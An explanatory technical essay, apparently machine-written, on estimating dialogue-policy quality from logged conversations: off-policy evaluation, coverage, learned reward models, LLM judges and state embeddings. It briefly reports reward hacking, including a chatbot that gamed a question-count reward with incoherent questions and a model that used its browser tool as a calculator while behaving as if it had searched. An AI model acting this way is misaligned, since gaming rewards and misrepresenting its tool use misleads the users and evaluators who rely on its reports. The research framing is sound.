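# Offline evaluation of dialogue policies from logged conversations using learned reward models

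## What is estimated when a dialogue policy is scored from old conversations?

A dialogue policy is the rule by which a conversational system chooses what to say next. In an older booking assistant, the rule picks one of a fixed set of moves, such as asking for a departure date. In a present-day chatbot, the policy is usually a large language model that writes the whole reply. Before releasing a new version of a policy, developers want to know how well it will do with users. Offline evaluation estimates this from past conversations generated using other policies. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions, estimating the value of one policy from data produced by another is called off-policy evaluation.

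The logging policy, also often called the behaviour policy, is whatever produced the recorded conversations. It may be an earlier model, a mixture of models, or human staff. The target policy is the new one, whose performance nobody has yet observed.

The alternative is to let the target policy talk to people and measure the result. Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues (2022), in *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, collected 400 conversations with paid workers for each of the four systems they compared. Collecting that many after every change during development would be far too slow and expensive. Live testing can also harm users, because a bad policy gives them bad advice. If the system also takes actions, a trial run can have irreversible side effects, as Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) note in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*.

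### The conversation as a decision process

In *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*, Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021) describe a conversation as a Markov decision process, in which an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. The next state depends only on the current state and action.

The state $s_t$ is the whole conversation before the system's turn $t$, so $s_1$ is the user's opening message. The action $a_t$ is the system's reply. The user then writes a message $u_t$, and the next state $s_{t+1}$ is $s_t$ followed by $a_t$ and $u_t$. Because the state contains everything said so far, the Markov assumption is mostly reasonable here, though the state omits facts about the user that never appear in the text, such as patience or an unstated budget.

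In this picture, the user is the environment. The uncertain part of the transition $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ is how the user will respond. In *Grounded in Reality*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a questioning policy on 1,600 dialogues between pharmacists and patients, and stress that this function cannot be queried offline. The log records how a patient answered the question that was asked, and nobody can go back to find out how the same patient would have answered a different one. Their policy also decides whether to continue or stop, so it helps determine how long the conversation lasts.

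The reward $r_t$ is a number that measures how well things went. It may arrive at every turn, as in Ozolcer and Bae's (2025) health-coaching study, *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, where participants could give each response one to five stars. It may also come only at the end. Jiang, Dai and colleagues set every reward before the last turn to zero and use a single final score for the whole exchange. Sometimes the reward depends on what the user does next. In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) treat a purchase or a resolved complaint as a signal that arrives with the user's next message. Few logged conversations carry any rating, so a learned model often supplies the rewards.

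A trajectory $\tau$ is one conversation written out as states, actions and rewards. Its return is the sum of its rewards,

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t ,$$

where $T$ is the number of system replies and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$ all rewards count in full. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a conversation that earns a single reward of 1 at its third reply has a return of 0.81, so slow success counts for less than quick success. The policy value is the average return the policy would earn if it held the conversations itself:

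$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\,[\,G(\tau)\,].$$

The target policy $\pi$ gives reply $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$, and $\mu$ is the logging policy. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's reply probabilities $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ and the users' response probabilities $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. Replacing $\mu$ with $\pi$ changes only the reply probabilities, because the users are the same. But different replies lead to different histories, so the new policy soon reaches states that were rare under $\mu$.

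### Three calculations from the same logs

People use old conversations to score a policy in at least three ways, and the results answer different questions.

Log averaging takes the mean return of the recorded conversations. With enough conversations, this mean approaches $V(\mu)$, the value of the logging policy. Liu and colleagues call it "severely biased" as an estimate for a different policy. A more accurate scoring model does not correct this bias, because the transcripts still contain the logging policy's replies.

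Next-reply scoring cuts each logged conversation at some point, has the target policy write one reply to the history so far, and scores that reply. It estimates

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu}\;\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\,[\,r(s,a)\,],$$

in which the histories come from the logging policy and only the last reply comes from the target policy.

Whole-conversation evaluation aims to estimate $V(\pi)$, the average return if the target policy had written every reply and users had reacted to each one.

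Next-reply scoring is popular because it is simple. Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues (2025), in *CONFETTI*, cut 109 human-written conversations at each point where the assistant should call a software function, and compare the model's call with the correct one. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) uses a learned evaluator to compare new models' replies with the original ones, and reports that the top models improve on the original in roughly 42 to 46% of cases. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analyse about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, regenerating replies with an unreleased model. Next-reply scoring covers the whole task when the task is one prompt and one response, as in the definition of value that Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) give in *OTROPE*.

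In longer conversations, scoring a new reply against a logged history leaves out how the user would have reacted to that reply and to the target policy's earlier ones. A clarifying question, for example, takes the user a little effort and helps only if the user responds and the system then makes good use of the response. A score for the question alone has to rest on guesses about all of that. The history before the new reply also consists of the logging policy's replies and what users said to them. If the target policy would have asked about the budget at the start, the user would have been in a different conversation by the fifth turn. *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a study of learned policies for open-ended dialogue, makes the same point, noting that such a policy can drive conversations that "follow a very different distribution" from the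 training data.

In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested how much the borrowed history affects the scores of role-playing chatbots. They took five real conversations of more than 20 turns, kept every user message, and rewrote the character's earlier lines to be better or worse. Four models then continued each version. Better histories raised the models' mean score by about 0.21 on a five-point scale, and worse ones lowered it by about 0.13. These shifts are modest, but they occurred without any change to the models and could decide a close comparison.

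Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TurnFlow*, found larger effects on individual verdicts. They picked scenarios in which one model had passed and another had failed, each in its own conversation with a simulated user. They then gave one model the other's frozen user messages, or the other's entire dialogue up to the final turn. Between 46 and 63% of the verdicts flipped to match the verdict of the model that supplied the history. When a model reused its own history, at most 4% flipped. Average pass rates differed little in a separate comparison, at 35.0% with replayed user messages and 36.5% in live interaction with the simulator. Because the pairs were chosen for disagreement and the users were simulated, the flip rates show how much a history can matter but don't measure how often it does.

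The standard success score on MultiWOZ, a large corpus of human conversations about topics such as hotels and restaurants, uses an even worse variant of the method, called pseudo-dialogues. The system under test writes all of the system's turns, while the user's turns come unchanged from the corpus, so the "user" may answer a question the system never asked. Lubis and colleagues compared this score with the success rates that paid workers reported. LAVA reached 94.8% on the corpus but 63% with people, while AuGPT reached 67% on the corpus and 91% with people. LAVA's corpus score was inflated partly because its training rewarded that score directly, but a score that checked real interaction would have been harder to inflate this way.

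The OpenAI work suggests otherwise. Williams and colleagues call their method "a single-turn approximation" that may miss how users and the model adapt to each other, but simulating further turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. I think this is because of what they measure.

The graders label only the final reply, checking it against 20 categories of misbehaviour, so the estimated quantity does not depend on the user's later reaction. It does depend on the borrowed conversation history. The researchers estimate that, with a perfectly faithful test environment, this history would have caused a largest error of about 2.5-fold. Next-reply scoring therefore suits questions about single replies much better than questions about whether conversations succeed.

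Ozolcer and Bae analyse their coaching logs turn by turn, as if each choice earned its reward immediately and had no effect on the next situation. They say they "do not claim unbiased long-horizon policy value".

### A one-turn example

The gap between log averaging and policy value already appears when the system makes just one decision. Suppose a support assistant has 100 logged conversations, each with a final score between 0 and 1. In 80 of them the logging policy asked a clarifying question, and the mean score was 0.5. In the other 20 it answered at once, and the mean score was 0.9. The log averages

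$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.58 .$$

Now take a target policy with the proportions reversed, which asks in 20% of conversations and answers at once in 80%. Its value is

$$0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.82 .$$

Both lines use the same logged scores. The second sum gives more weight to the better-scoring choice because the target policy makes that choice more often. This reweighting is much harder for long conversations.

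The figure of 0.82 depends heavily on 20 conversations. If their true mean were 0.8 instead of 0.9, the log average would fall by 0.02 and the target policy's value by 0.08.

It also assumes that the users who got an immediate answer resemble those who did not. If the logging policy answered immediately only when the request was simple, then 0.9 is the score for simple requests, and the target policy may do worse when it answers hard ones immediately. Comparing users only within the same state removes this problem if the state records what made a request simple. Randomness in the logging policy also helps, and Agarwal and Kakade (2019), in their lecture notes *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, describe randomised data collection as the general solution when the target policy is not known in advance. They also point out that the question is counterfactual, because it concerns what would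 have happened if the target policy had been running when the data were collected. The estimate predicts future performance only if users and their requests stay much the same.

### Coverage

Suppose instead that the logging policy always asked a clarifying question. All 100 conversations now have a mean score of 0.5, and the value of the target policy is

$$0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times x = 0.10 + 0.8x ,$$

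where $x$ is the mean score of immediate answers. Nothing in the log bears on $x$. It could be anything from 0 to 1, so the value could be anything from 0.10 to 0.90, and a million more conversations of the same kind would not narrow the range. A reward model will still produce a number for $x$ if someone asks it to score invented answers, but that number reflects the model's own generalisation and not any observed user.

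Coverage, also called overlap or support, is the extent to which the logs contain the situations and replies that the target policy would produce. Agarwal and Kakade state the formal condition for a single decision:

$$\text{if } \pi(a \mid s) > 0, \text{ then } \mu(a \mid s) > 0 .$$

The logging policy must have had some chance of saying anything the target policy might say. If the two policies systematically disagree in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of situations, a bias on the order of $\varepsilon$ is in general unavoidable. In the example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.8, which equals the width of the range.

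In a longer conversation, the condition has to hold in every state the target policy can reach, and coverage shrinks with each turn. If the logging policy picks the target policy's preferred kind of reply one time in five, it does so five times running in only one conversation out of 3,125. Free text reduces coverage further because two policies rarely produce the same sentence. Ozolcer and Bae avoid this problem by evaluating only which of three tools the coach uses, if any, and whether its style is concise or detailed, which leaves eight combinations. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues suggest collecting more varied logs, for example by prompting the deployed model to vary its tone, length and use of emoji at random.

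### Ranking policies and estimating their value

Inaccurate estimates can still rank policies correctly. Suppose an estimator puts the logging policy of the example at 0.46 and the target policy at 0.70, each 0.12 too low. Someone choosing between the two would still pick the better one, but someone who required a score of 0.8 before release would wrongly hold back the target policy. An error shared by all policies leaves their order intact, but one that favours some policies over others can reverse it, as the corpus score did with LAVA and AuGPT. Researchers often measure how well an estimator orders policies with a rank correlation, usually Spearman's, which runs from -1 for a fully reversed order to 1 for a perfect one.

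Williams and colleagues check their forecasts against real traffic separately for the direction of change and for the rate itself. Among disallowed-content categories whose actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13. Predicting the rates was harder. Their worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2.

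## Where does the score come from when few conversations have been rated?

The support-assistant example assumed that all 100 logged conversations had a score. In practice, few do, because a rater must first read or listen to each conversation. In *F-Actor* (2026), a study of spoken dialogue models, 12 researchers each took 56 minutes on average to rate 60 dialogues. Ratings of whole conversations are especially scarce. *MEDAL* (2025), which surveys collections of rated dialogues, counts 4,839 ratings of single turns but only 277 of whole dialogues in the test set of DSTC11, a research competition.

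Developers score the unrated conversations using records of whether the task succeeded, the user's behaviour, models trained on the few rated conversations, or language models prompted to act as judges.

### Ratings and task outcomes

A rating at the end of a conversation is the most direct evidence of what the user thought, but it can be unreliable. In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) found that paid testers of a telephone guide to restaurants in Cambridge forgot parts of the task and gave inconsistent ratings. Real users often don't want to prolong a call to give feedback, and if those who do are unusually pleased or annoyed, their average rating misrepresents everyone else.

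Measuring whether a dialogue completed its task doesn't require the user's opinion, but it does require knowing what the user wanted. In one of Su and colleagues' examples, the tester's instructions said to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The tester forgot to ask for the address, received everything they did ask for, and called the dialogue a success. The automatic check recorded a failure. This check is rarely possible with real users because nobody knows their goals in advance. A purchase or a cancelled subscription is easy to record, but it also depends on things the conversation did not affect, such as price.

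Outcomes can be combined with other costs. For a dialogue of $N$ turns, Su and colleagues set the return to

$$G = 20 \times \mathbb{1}[\text{success}] - N ,$$

where the bracketed term is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A success in 5 turns earns 15, a success in 12 turns earns 8, and a failure in 5 turns earns −5. A success that takes 26 turns earns −6, which is worse than the quick failure. Whoever chooses the number 20 is deciding how much of the user's time a success is worth, and a different choice could reverse the order of two policies.

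### Signals in the user's next message

Users reveal something about their satisfaction in every message, so implicit signals are far more plentiful than ratings. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) collected 14,232 pairs of a user message and a chatbot reply, using more than 40 chatbots, in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They computed several rewards from these logs, including how positive the user's words were, how often the user typed "ha", how many words the user wrote, how long the conversation lasted, how close the reply was to the user's message in embedding space, and how many questions the bot asked. Users could also vote individual replies up or down.

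The researchers trained a separate chatbot on each of eight rewards, without any new conversations. They then paid workers to talk to each bot and rate it on five seven-point scales, for a maximum total of 35. The bot trained on user sentiment scored highest, at 15.4. The one trained on votes scored 13.0, which the researchers attributed to users voting too rarely to provide a good training signal.

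This ordering did not hold up well. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) used 45,179 pairs and about 30 candidate rewards. They first checked which rewards were higher for replies that users had voted up, and conversation length failed this check. They then trained new bots and tested them with 80 people. This time the sentiment bot scored 14.4 and the vote bot 14.5. The best of the reward-trained bots, which was rewarded for avoiding repetition, scored 15.5. Jaques and colleagues conclude that implicit signals outperform votes, but the vote bot came third of eight. The plain language model, which had no reward training, scored 16.0. The margins of error were around two points, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

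These live tests also evaluate the reward and the training method together. Votes that are too sparse for training a chatbot may still be useful for evaluating one, if the people who vote are typical users.

The 2019 experiments also showed that a policy can easily exploit a reward that depends on its own words. One version, trained without a penalty for straying from ordinary language, asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum length, with lines such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, the bot trained on the question reward came second of the eight. An offline evaluation that counted questions would have given the incoherent bot an excellent score. Rewards based on the user's reaction are harder to exploit, but Jaques and colleagues found that the method with the most reward from users in its best conversations did not have the highest quality ratings.

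The other speaker's reaction can also measure progress towards a goal. *Dual Hierarchical Dialogue Policy Learning for Legal Inquisitive Conversational Agents* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trains a system to question attorneys as a US Supreme Court justice would. A question scores higher if the attorney's next answer is close in meaning to the case's conclusion, introduces new words, and is short. The shortness term is minus the logarithm of the answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words), so a one-token answer gets 0 and a 20-token answer about −3. The reward relies on a guess about why the attorney answered that way. A bare "no" may mean that the question was well aimed, or that the attorney was avoiding it.

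### Training a model on the rated conversations

If people have rated some conversations, a model can learn to predict ratings for the rest. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017) did this for single replies with a model called ADEM. Its predictions correlated with human scores much better than metrics that count the words a reply shares with a reference answer. ADEM could also evaluate chatbots that were not in its training data. Around the same time, a chatbot in Amazon's Alexa Prize competition used a learned reward.

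The simplest training objective is squared error. If $y_i$ is the rating of conversation $\tau_i$ and $R_\phi$ is the reward model with adjustable parameters $\phi$, training minimises

$$L(\phi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(R_\phi(\tau_i) - y_i\bigr)^2 .$$

When two nearly identical conversations have ratings of 2 and 4, the best prediction for both is 3. A model trained this way learns to predict the average rating of similar conversations. This suits offline evaluation because policy value is also an average. If new conversations resemble the rated ones, the mean prediction over many of them will be close to the mean rating they would have received.

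People are often better at comparing two conversations than at giving one an absolute score, as Su and colleagues note. Comparisons need a different loss. If a rater preferred conversation $\tau^+$ to $\tau^-$, the usual pairwise preference loss is

$$L(\phi) = -\log \sigma\bigl(R_\phi(\tau^+) - R_\phi(\tau^-)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two conversations' scores into the predicted probability that a rater will choose the first. Suppose the model gives one conversation 1.2 and another 0.2. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the first conversation and 1.31 if the rater chose the second. With many raters, training pushes the gap towards the value that matches their choices, which is about 1 if 73% prefer the first conversation.

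When a reward model is trained on comparisons, the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.2, so the scale has no natural zero. The model can help rank policies, but it can't estimate their value. Summing its scores for individual turns can make even the ranking wrong. Raising every turn's score by 1 leaves the training loss unchanged, but adds 10 points to a ten-turn conversation and only 4 to a four-turn conversation.

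Su and colleagues reduced the number of ratings they needed by asking for one only when their reward model was uncertain. The model was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. After each call, it estimated the probability that the user would rate the dialogue a success. After an initial period in which it asked more often, the system asked the user for a rating only if this probability was between 0.15 and 0.85, and otherwise used the model's prediction.

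Across three runs of 850 dialogues each, the system asked users to rate 454 dialogues, or 18% of the total. The restaurant policy learned from these rewards during the runs. Between the 500th and 850th dialogue, it satisfied 90.9% of users, compared with 87.1% for a policy trained on every user's rating. The researchers suggest that training was less sensitive to careless ratings because their reward model allows for noise.

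The reward model alone scored the remaining 2,096 dialogues. Users considered 204 of these dialogues failures, and the model correctly identified only 52% of those. It almost never labelled a successful dialogue a failure. Su and colleagues attribute the missed failures to imbalance in the data, since the policy was improving and most dialogues succeeded.

These errors did not prevent the policy from learning, but they would matter more in an evaluation. The success rate in these dialogues was 90.3% according to users' ratings, but about 94.9% according to the model's predictions. The error would be larger for worse policies. If a policy failed 40% of the time and the model caught the same 52% of failures, the estimated failure rate would be 21%. The model would still rank the two policies correctly, but it would underestimate the gap between them by about half.

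Developers cannot question users during an offline evaluation because the users have already left, but they can still use the same rule to choose which logged conversations to send to human raters. The rule would not have found the missed failures here, because the model was confident about all of them.

### Scoring turns and scoring conversations

A reward model can score each reply or the conversation as a whole. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (2025) prompts a judge to score the last reply of a travel platform's negotiating agent in a call with a hotel. The judge reads the call, starts from 0, and deducts points for faults in that reply, such as 20 points for going beyond price negotiation. *CoReflect* (2026) rates the whole conversation. Its judge makes a short observation about every reply, then combines these into strengths and weaknesses of the conversation before rating it.

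Turn-level scores show where a conversation went wrong, but they can miss problems that no single reply reveals. A bot that asks five reasonable questions, one at a time, may score well on each and still exhaust the user. *CPO* (2025), a study of role-playing chatbots, has a language model compare whole dialogues to reduce bias from judging utterances locally.

A single final score has the opposite weakness. It captures the overall result but does not show which replies produced it. This is called the credit assignment problem. *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy to ask clarifying questions and gives each conversation one reward, which it credits equally to every action. If a conversation of six replies earns 0.8, each reply gets a weight of 0.8, even one that annoyed the user.

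This can average out over many conversations, because annoying replies will appear more often in those with low scores, but it takes a lot of data. If a certain kind of reply lowers the chance of success from 90% to 80%, detecting the drop reliably from final outcomes takes about 200 conversations with the reply and 200 without it, even if the two groups are otherwise alike. An estimator needs credit assignment to work out how a different choice in the middle of a conversation would have changed the result, but not to average the scores of a policy's own conversations.

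An agent rewarded only for the quality of its final answer could also keep asking questions forever, since each reply from the user makes a correct answer more likely. Mukherjee and colleagues point out this problem and suggest discounting the reward for each extra step.

### Rewards from what an expert later learned

Wei and colleagues trained a questioning policy on pharmacists' conversations and got a reward for every turn without collecting ratings. They cut a logged conversation at some point and have a language model read the rest and list the important new facts that the pharmacist went on to obtain. The policy then writes its own question for the same point, and a language model grades it using a second prompt. The question gets 1 if it aims precisely at one of the listed facts, 0.5 if it is relevant but imprecise, and 0 if it is irrelevant.

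If the list is empty, the right decision is to stop, and otherwise it is to continue. Apart from a term that regulates format and length, the reward is

$$R = R_s\,(1 + \beta R_a) ,$$

where $R_s$ is 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one, $R_a$ is the grade of the question, and $\beta$ sets how much the question counts. With $\beta = 1$, a precise question at the right time earns 2 and an irrelevant one earns 1. Any question earns 0 if the pharmacist already had everything needed.

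The method still needs a little human work. Wei and colleagues adjust the wording of the grading prompt to minimise the squared error between the resulting scores and a small set of human scores. They also keep generic facts off the list. For example, pharmacists often ask about pregnancy before recommending a drug, and a policy rewarded for this could learn to ask everyone about it.

The rewards come from real patients' answers, so they don't require a simulated user. But the pharmacist's path is the standard, so a valuable question about something the pharmacist never covered cannot receive the full reward. The researchers acknowledge that their policy inherits human habits such as finishing in three to five turns. Because each question follows a logged history, the score also has the limitations of next-reply scoring.

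On the 400 test dialogues, training a 7-billion-parameter model raised its share of precisely targeted questions from 13% to 41% and the share of conversations it ended at the right point from 16% to 93%. A 32-billion-parameter model did slightly worse overall on this test, but it was clearly better in the company's production setting, with over 100 times as much data, and the company deployed it.

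The deployed model recommends over-the-counter medicines to thousands of users a day. In a four-week live test, it scored 93% on completeness of information, and 88% of its questions counted as good. Conversations led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as in historical data from a service staffed by people. The test included a control group that used the previous model, but Wei and colleagues give the purchase figure relative to the historical data instead, so differences in customers or timing could explain some of the increase. They also call the model "superior" to experts in the abstract but "comparable" to them in the conclusion.

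The results show that a policy with high offline scores can work well in practice. Wei and colleagues also take them as strong evidence that the scores predict live success, but establishing this would require deploying several policies with different scores and comparing how well they work.

### Language models as referees

A language model can also score conversations from written instructions alone, with no training on ratings. Most researchers call this an LLM judge, and some call it a referee. The two terms seem to mean the same thing in work on dialogue.

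The judge can be instructed to give a general score or to report a specific fact. *LLM-Eval* (2023) requests scores on a numerical scale, using nearly the same prompt for a single reply as for a whole dialogue. *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (2023) uses more concrete questions. For emotional support, the judge answers a multiple-choice question about whether the patient's problem has been solved. It answers several times, with some randomness, and the conversation counts as complete when the value computed from its answers passes a threshold. For bargaining, the judge determines whether the two sides reached a deal and extracts the price.

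The judge has to infer the user's satisfaction from the text alone. A model call costs much less than an hour of human work, but the cost adds up over a large log. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) used a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, as its judge during training because Claude Opus 4.5 was too expensive. Qwen's scores correlated with Claude's at above 0.5 on two criteria. But Claude's scores correlated with human judgements at only 0.34 for intentionality and 0.35 for style, so Qwen's agreement with Claude was weak evidence that it agreed with people.

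Agreement between judges and people on whole conversations varies widely. *MultiTalk* (2026) reports some of the highest agreement, measured on 100 samples of spoken conversation among several parties. Across three groups of criteria, Spearman correlations were between 0.84 and 0.89 for Gemma-4-31B and between 0.73 and 0.77 for Qwen3.5-27B. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) also found high agreement on accuracy, comprehensibility and satisfaction, comparable to agreement between people.

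Some of the low figures reflect disagreement among the human raters. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators and two language models judged which dialogue in each of 175 pairs a user would find more satisfying. Annotators agreed with the models in 59% of ratings, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.34, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. They agreed with each other in only 47% of cases, with a kappa of 0.19. One reason for the mismatch was that annotators called 22% of the comparisons a tie, while the models rarely did. When the two models agreed and the annotator did not choose a tie, the annotator sided with the models 83% of the time. Disagreement between judges could therefore help identify conversations that need a human rating.

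Judges usually agree better with people when the criteria are specific. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), a study of practice interviews for clinical training, people barely agreed with each other about naturalness, fluency or coherence, though the sample had only 12 dialogues. The judge's correlation with them on naturalness was 0.08. When the judge scored 67 dialogues against an examination checklist, the intraclass correlation, another measure of agreement, was 0.41. It was 0.85 for exercises with only a patient and no documents. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) used a rubric written specifically for each item and obtained kappas from 0.77 to 0.87 over 1,712 grades. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) is an exception, because its judge agreed with people most closely on empathy and respectful tone.

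Kappa can also be low when nearly every conversation is rated highly. *ES-MemEval* (2026) compared a judge's ratings with people's ratings on emotional-support dialogues from two systems. The judge and the people gave identical ratings 70% of the time for the first system and 87% for the second, but kappa fell from 0.57 for the first to 0.19 for the second. People had rated the second system so uniformly high that most of the agreement could have happened by chance.

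A judge can misrate some conversations and still compare policies correctly, because random errors tend to cancel in an average. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) tested this with 360 dialogues between coding agents and users. On coherence, the judge's agreement with people was moderate (kappa 0.51), but among pairs of systems that people had rated significantly differently, it picked the better one 84% of the time. On naturalness, where kappa was 0.70, it picked the better system in every such pair. These were the easier comparisons, since the test left out pairs that people did not clearly separate.

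Errors in the same direction do not cancel out, and they can be worse for some policies than others, especially policies trained to score well with the judge. Comparing several judges reveals only part of the problem. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), three judges made 77,481 decisions with a kappa of 0.84 and ranked the tested models almost identically, but one judge was consistently three to four percentage points more lenient, and the judges' scores for one model differed by 8.7 points. Agreement among the judges also does not show whether people would have ranked the models the same way.

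## How is a conversation turned into a state that an estimator can use?

An estimator compares what happened after different replies in the same situation, but two logged conversations are almost never in the same situation. Suppose that every message could take only 20 equally likely wordings, far fewer than real language allows. By the system's fourth turn, the history contains seven messages and could take $20^7$, or 1.28 billion, forms. A million logged conversations would contain only about 400 pairs with matching histories.

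An estimator needs a representation in which similar conversations are close together, so that the outcome of one is evidence about the others. This is usually a state embedding, a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers that a language model computes from the conversation so far.

### From transcript to vector

Developers first decide how much of the conversation to encode. The latest message alone is often not enough. In an example from *Never the Number* (2026), a user asks about phone sales, which the assistant takes to mean sales in a particular city. The user then asks how many premium-tier stores there are, without naming the city, and finally which store sells the most of one phone. The last question could be about every store in the city or only the premium ones. To handle such cases, the developers replaced an embedding based mainly on the preceding turn with one updated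 at each turn from the whole record. However, many small encoders accept at most 512 tokens, so longer conversations have to be cut, summarised or encoded in pieces.

The encoder produces a vector for each token, and pooling reduces these to one. Developers can average the vectors, take the last one, or take the vector of a special token placed before the text, as *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) does. Averaging can dilute a short but decisive message, such as "no", in a long conversation.

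Developers can freeze the encoder, using it as it is, or fine-tune it on data from the task, as Jiang, Dai and colleagues do with RoBERTa. Some evidence on this choice comes from causal inference, where researchers face a one-step version of the same problem when a text influences both which treatment someone receives and the outcome. *From Text to Treatment Effects* (2024) tested two off-the-shelf encoders and found that their embeddings made up for missing information about the true confounding variables only "to some extent". *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference* (2019) trained embeddings to predict both the treatment and the outcome. On partly simulated data, these gave the most accurate estimates at every level of confounding.

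A longer vector can hold more information, but it is harder to learn from. Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025), in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations*, explain this with a standard result from statistics. If the function to be learned takes $d$ numbers as input and has $s$ bounded derivatives, the best achievable error with $n$ examples shrinks in proportion to

$$n^{-s/(2s+d)} .$$

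Reliable margins of error often require the estimation error to shrink at a rate of about $n^{-1/4}$, so the function's number of derivatives, $s$, must be at least half the vector's length, $d$. For a vector of 1,024 numbers, the function would need 512 derivatives, which is unrealistic. Embeddings of real text probably vary in far fewer directions than they have numbers, but even 30 directions would require 15 derivatives. Schulte and colleagues show that neural networks can still learn fast enough if the function is also built up from simpler ones.

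They also warn against methods that look for a few important coordinates, such as the lasso and decision trees, because the individual coordinates of an embedding have no fixed meaning. Rotating the space preserves the information but spreads it over different coordinates.

The estimator needs the system's reply as a separate input, so that the reply can vary while the history stays the same. Encoding the reply as free text preserves its wording, while sorting replies into a few dialogue moves, as Ozolcer and Bae do, gives better coverage. But these labels hide differences in quality. If the logging policy asked clear questions and the target policy asks confusing ones, both kinds are labelled "ask a question", and the target policy gets credit for questions it would not have asked.

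### What the vector must preserve

A vector can leave out a great deal without harming the estimate. Hao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States*, use a condition called model-irrelevance to define what it must keep. Let $\phi(s)$ be the vector for history $s$, and suppose that two histories $s$ and $\tilde s$ have the same vector. Then for every action $a$ and every possible next vector $z$,

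$$R(s,a) = R(\tilde s,a) \quad\text{and}\quad P(\phi(s')=z \mid s,a) = P(\phi(s')=z \mid \tilde s,a),$$

where $R$ is the expected reward and $s'$ is the next history. In other words, the same reply must earn the same reward on average and lead to the same next vectors with the same probabilities. When evaluating one policy, this matters only for replies that the policy might give.

The target policy must also behave the same way in both histories. Hao and colleagues ensure this by appending the target policy's action probabilities to the vector, which is practical when the policy chooses among a few actions but not when it generates free text.

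One paper proves that compressing the state further generally reduces the estimator's error if the compression preserves what later rewards and states depend on. Otherwise, the estimate "will suffer from a large bias". The tests used two video games and two control tasks, with almost 300 irrelevant variables added to each control task. The same estimator did better with every kind of compressed state than with the full state.

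*Abstract Reward Processes* (2024) proves that estimates based on abstract states can converge to the true value as the log grows, but they may still be inaccurate when the log is limited. In the comparison by Hao and colleagues, the paper's method had the lowest error on one of the games and the highest in the other three environments.

Semantic similarity does not guarantee equal rewards or next states. "It works now, thanks" and "it still doesn't work, thanks" share a topic, a tone and most of their words, so a general-purpose encoder may place them close together, even though they call for opposite decisions about whether to end the conversation. Conversely, conversations about a forgotten password and a late parcel differ widely in meaning, but asking for the account number might be equally useful in both.

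The requirement is weaker for a single decision. Schulte and colleagues note that predictions based on the vector may then be wrong for individual texts, as long as they are right on average for each action. This is enough to evaluate a policy that always takes the same action, but generally not one that chooses its action after reading the text.

### Two situations merged into one vector

Suppose a support assistant has to decide whether to close a conversation. Closing earns 1 if the user's problem is solved, which is true in half of the cases, and 0 otherwise. The logging policy closes only the solved cases. The encoder gives solved and unsolved cases the same vector, perhaps because the window cut off the user's message saying that the fix had failed.

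Every logged closing now scores 1. A model fitted to the log predicts a reward of 1 for closing, so a target policy that always closes has an estimated value of 1.0. Its true value is

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5 .$$

Reweighting the log gives the same wrong estimate because both methods use the same faulty merged vector. Given that vector, the logging policy closes half the time and the target policy always does, so each logged closing gets a weight of 2 and the estimate is $0.5 \times 2 \times 1 = 1.0$. More conversations would make this estimate look more certain without correcting it.

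If the two situations had separate vectors, we could see that the log contains no closings of unsolved cases, a gap in coverage that the merged vector hid. We could then conclude only that the value lies between 0.5 and 1.

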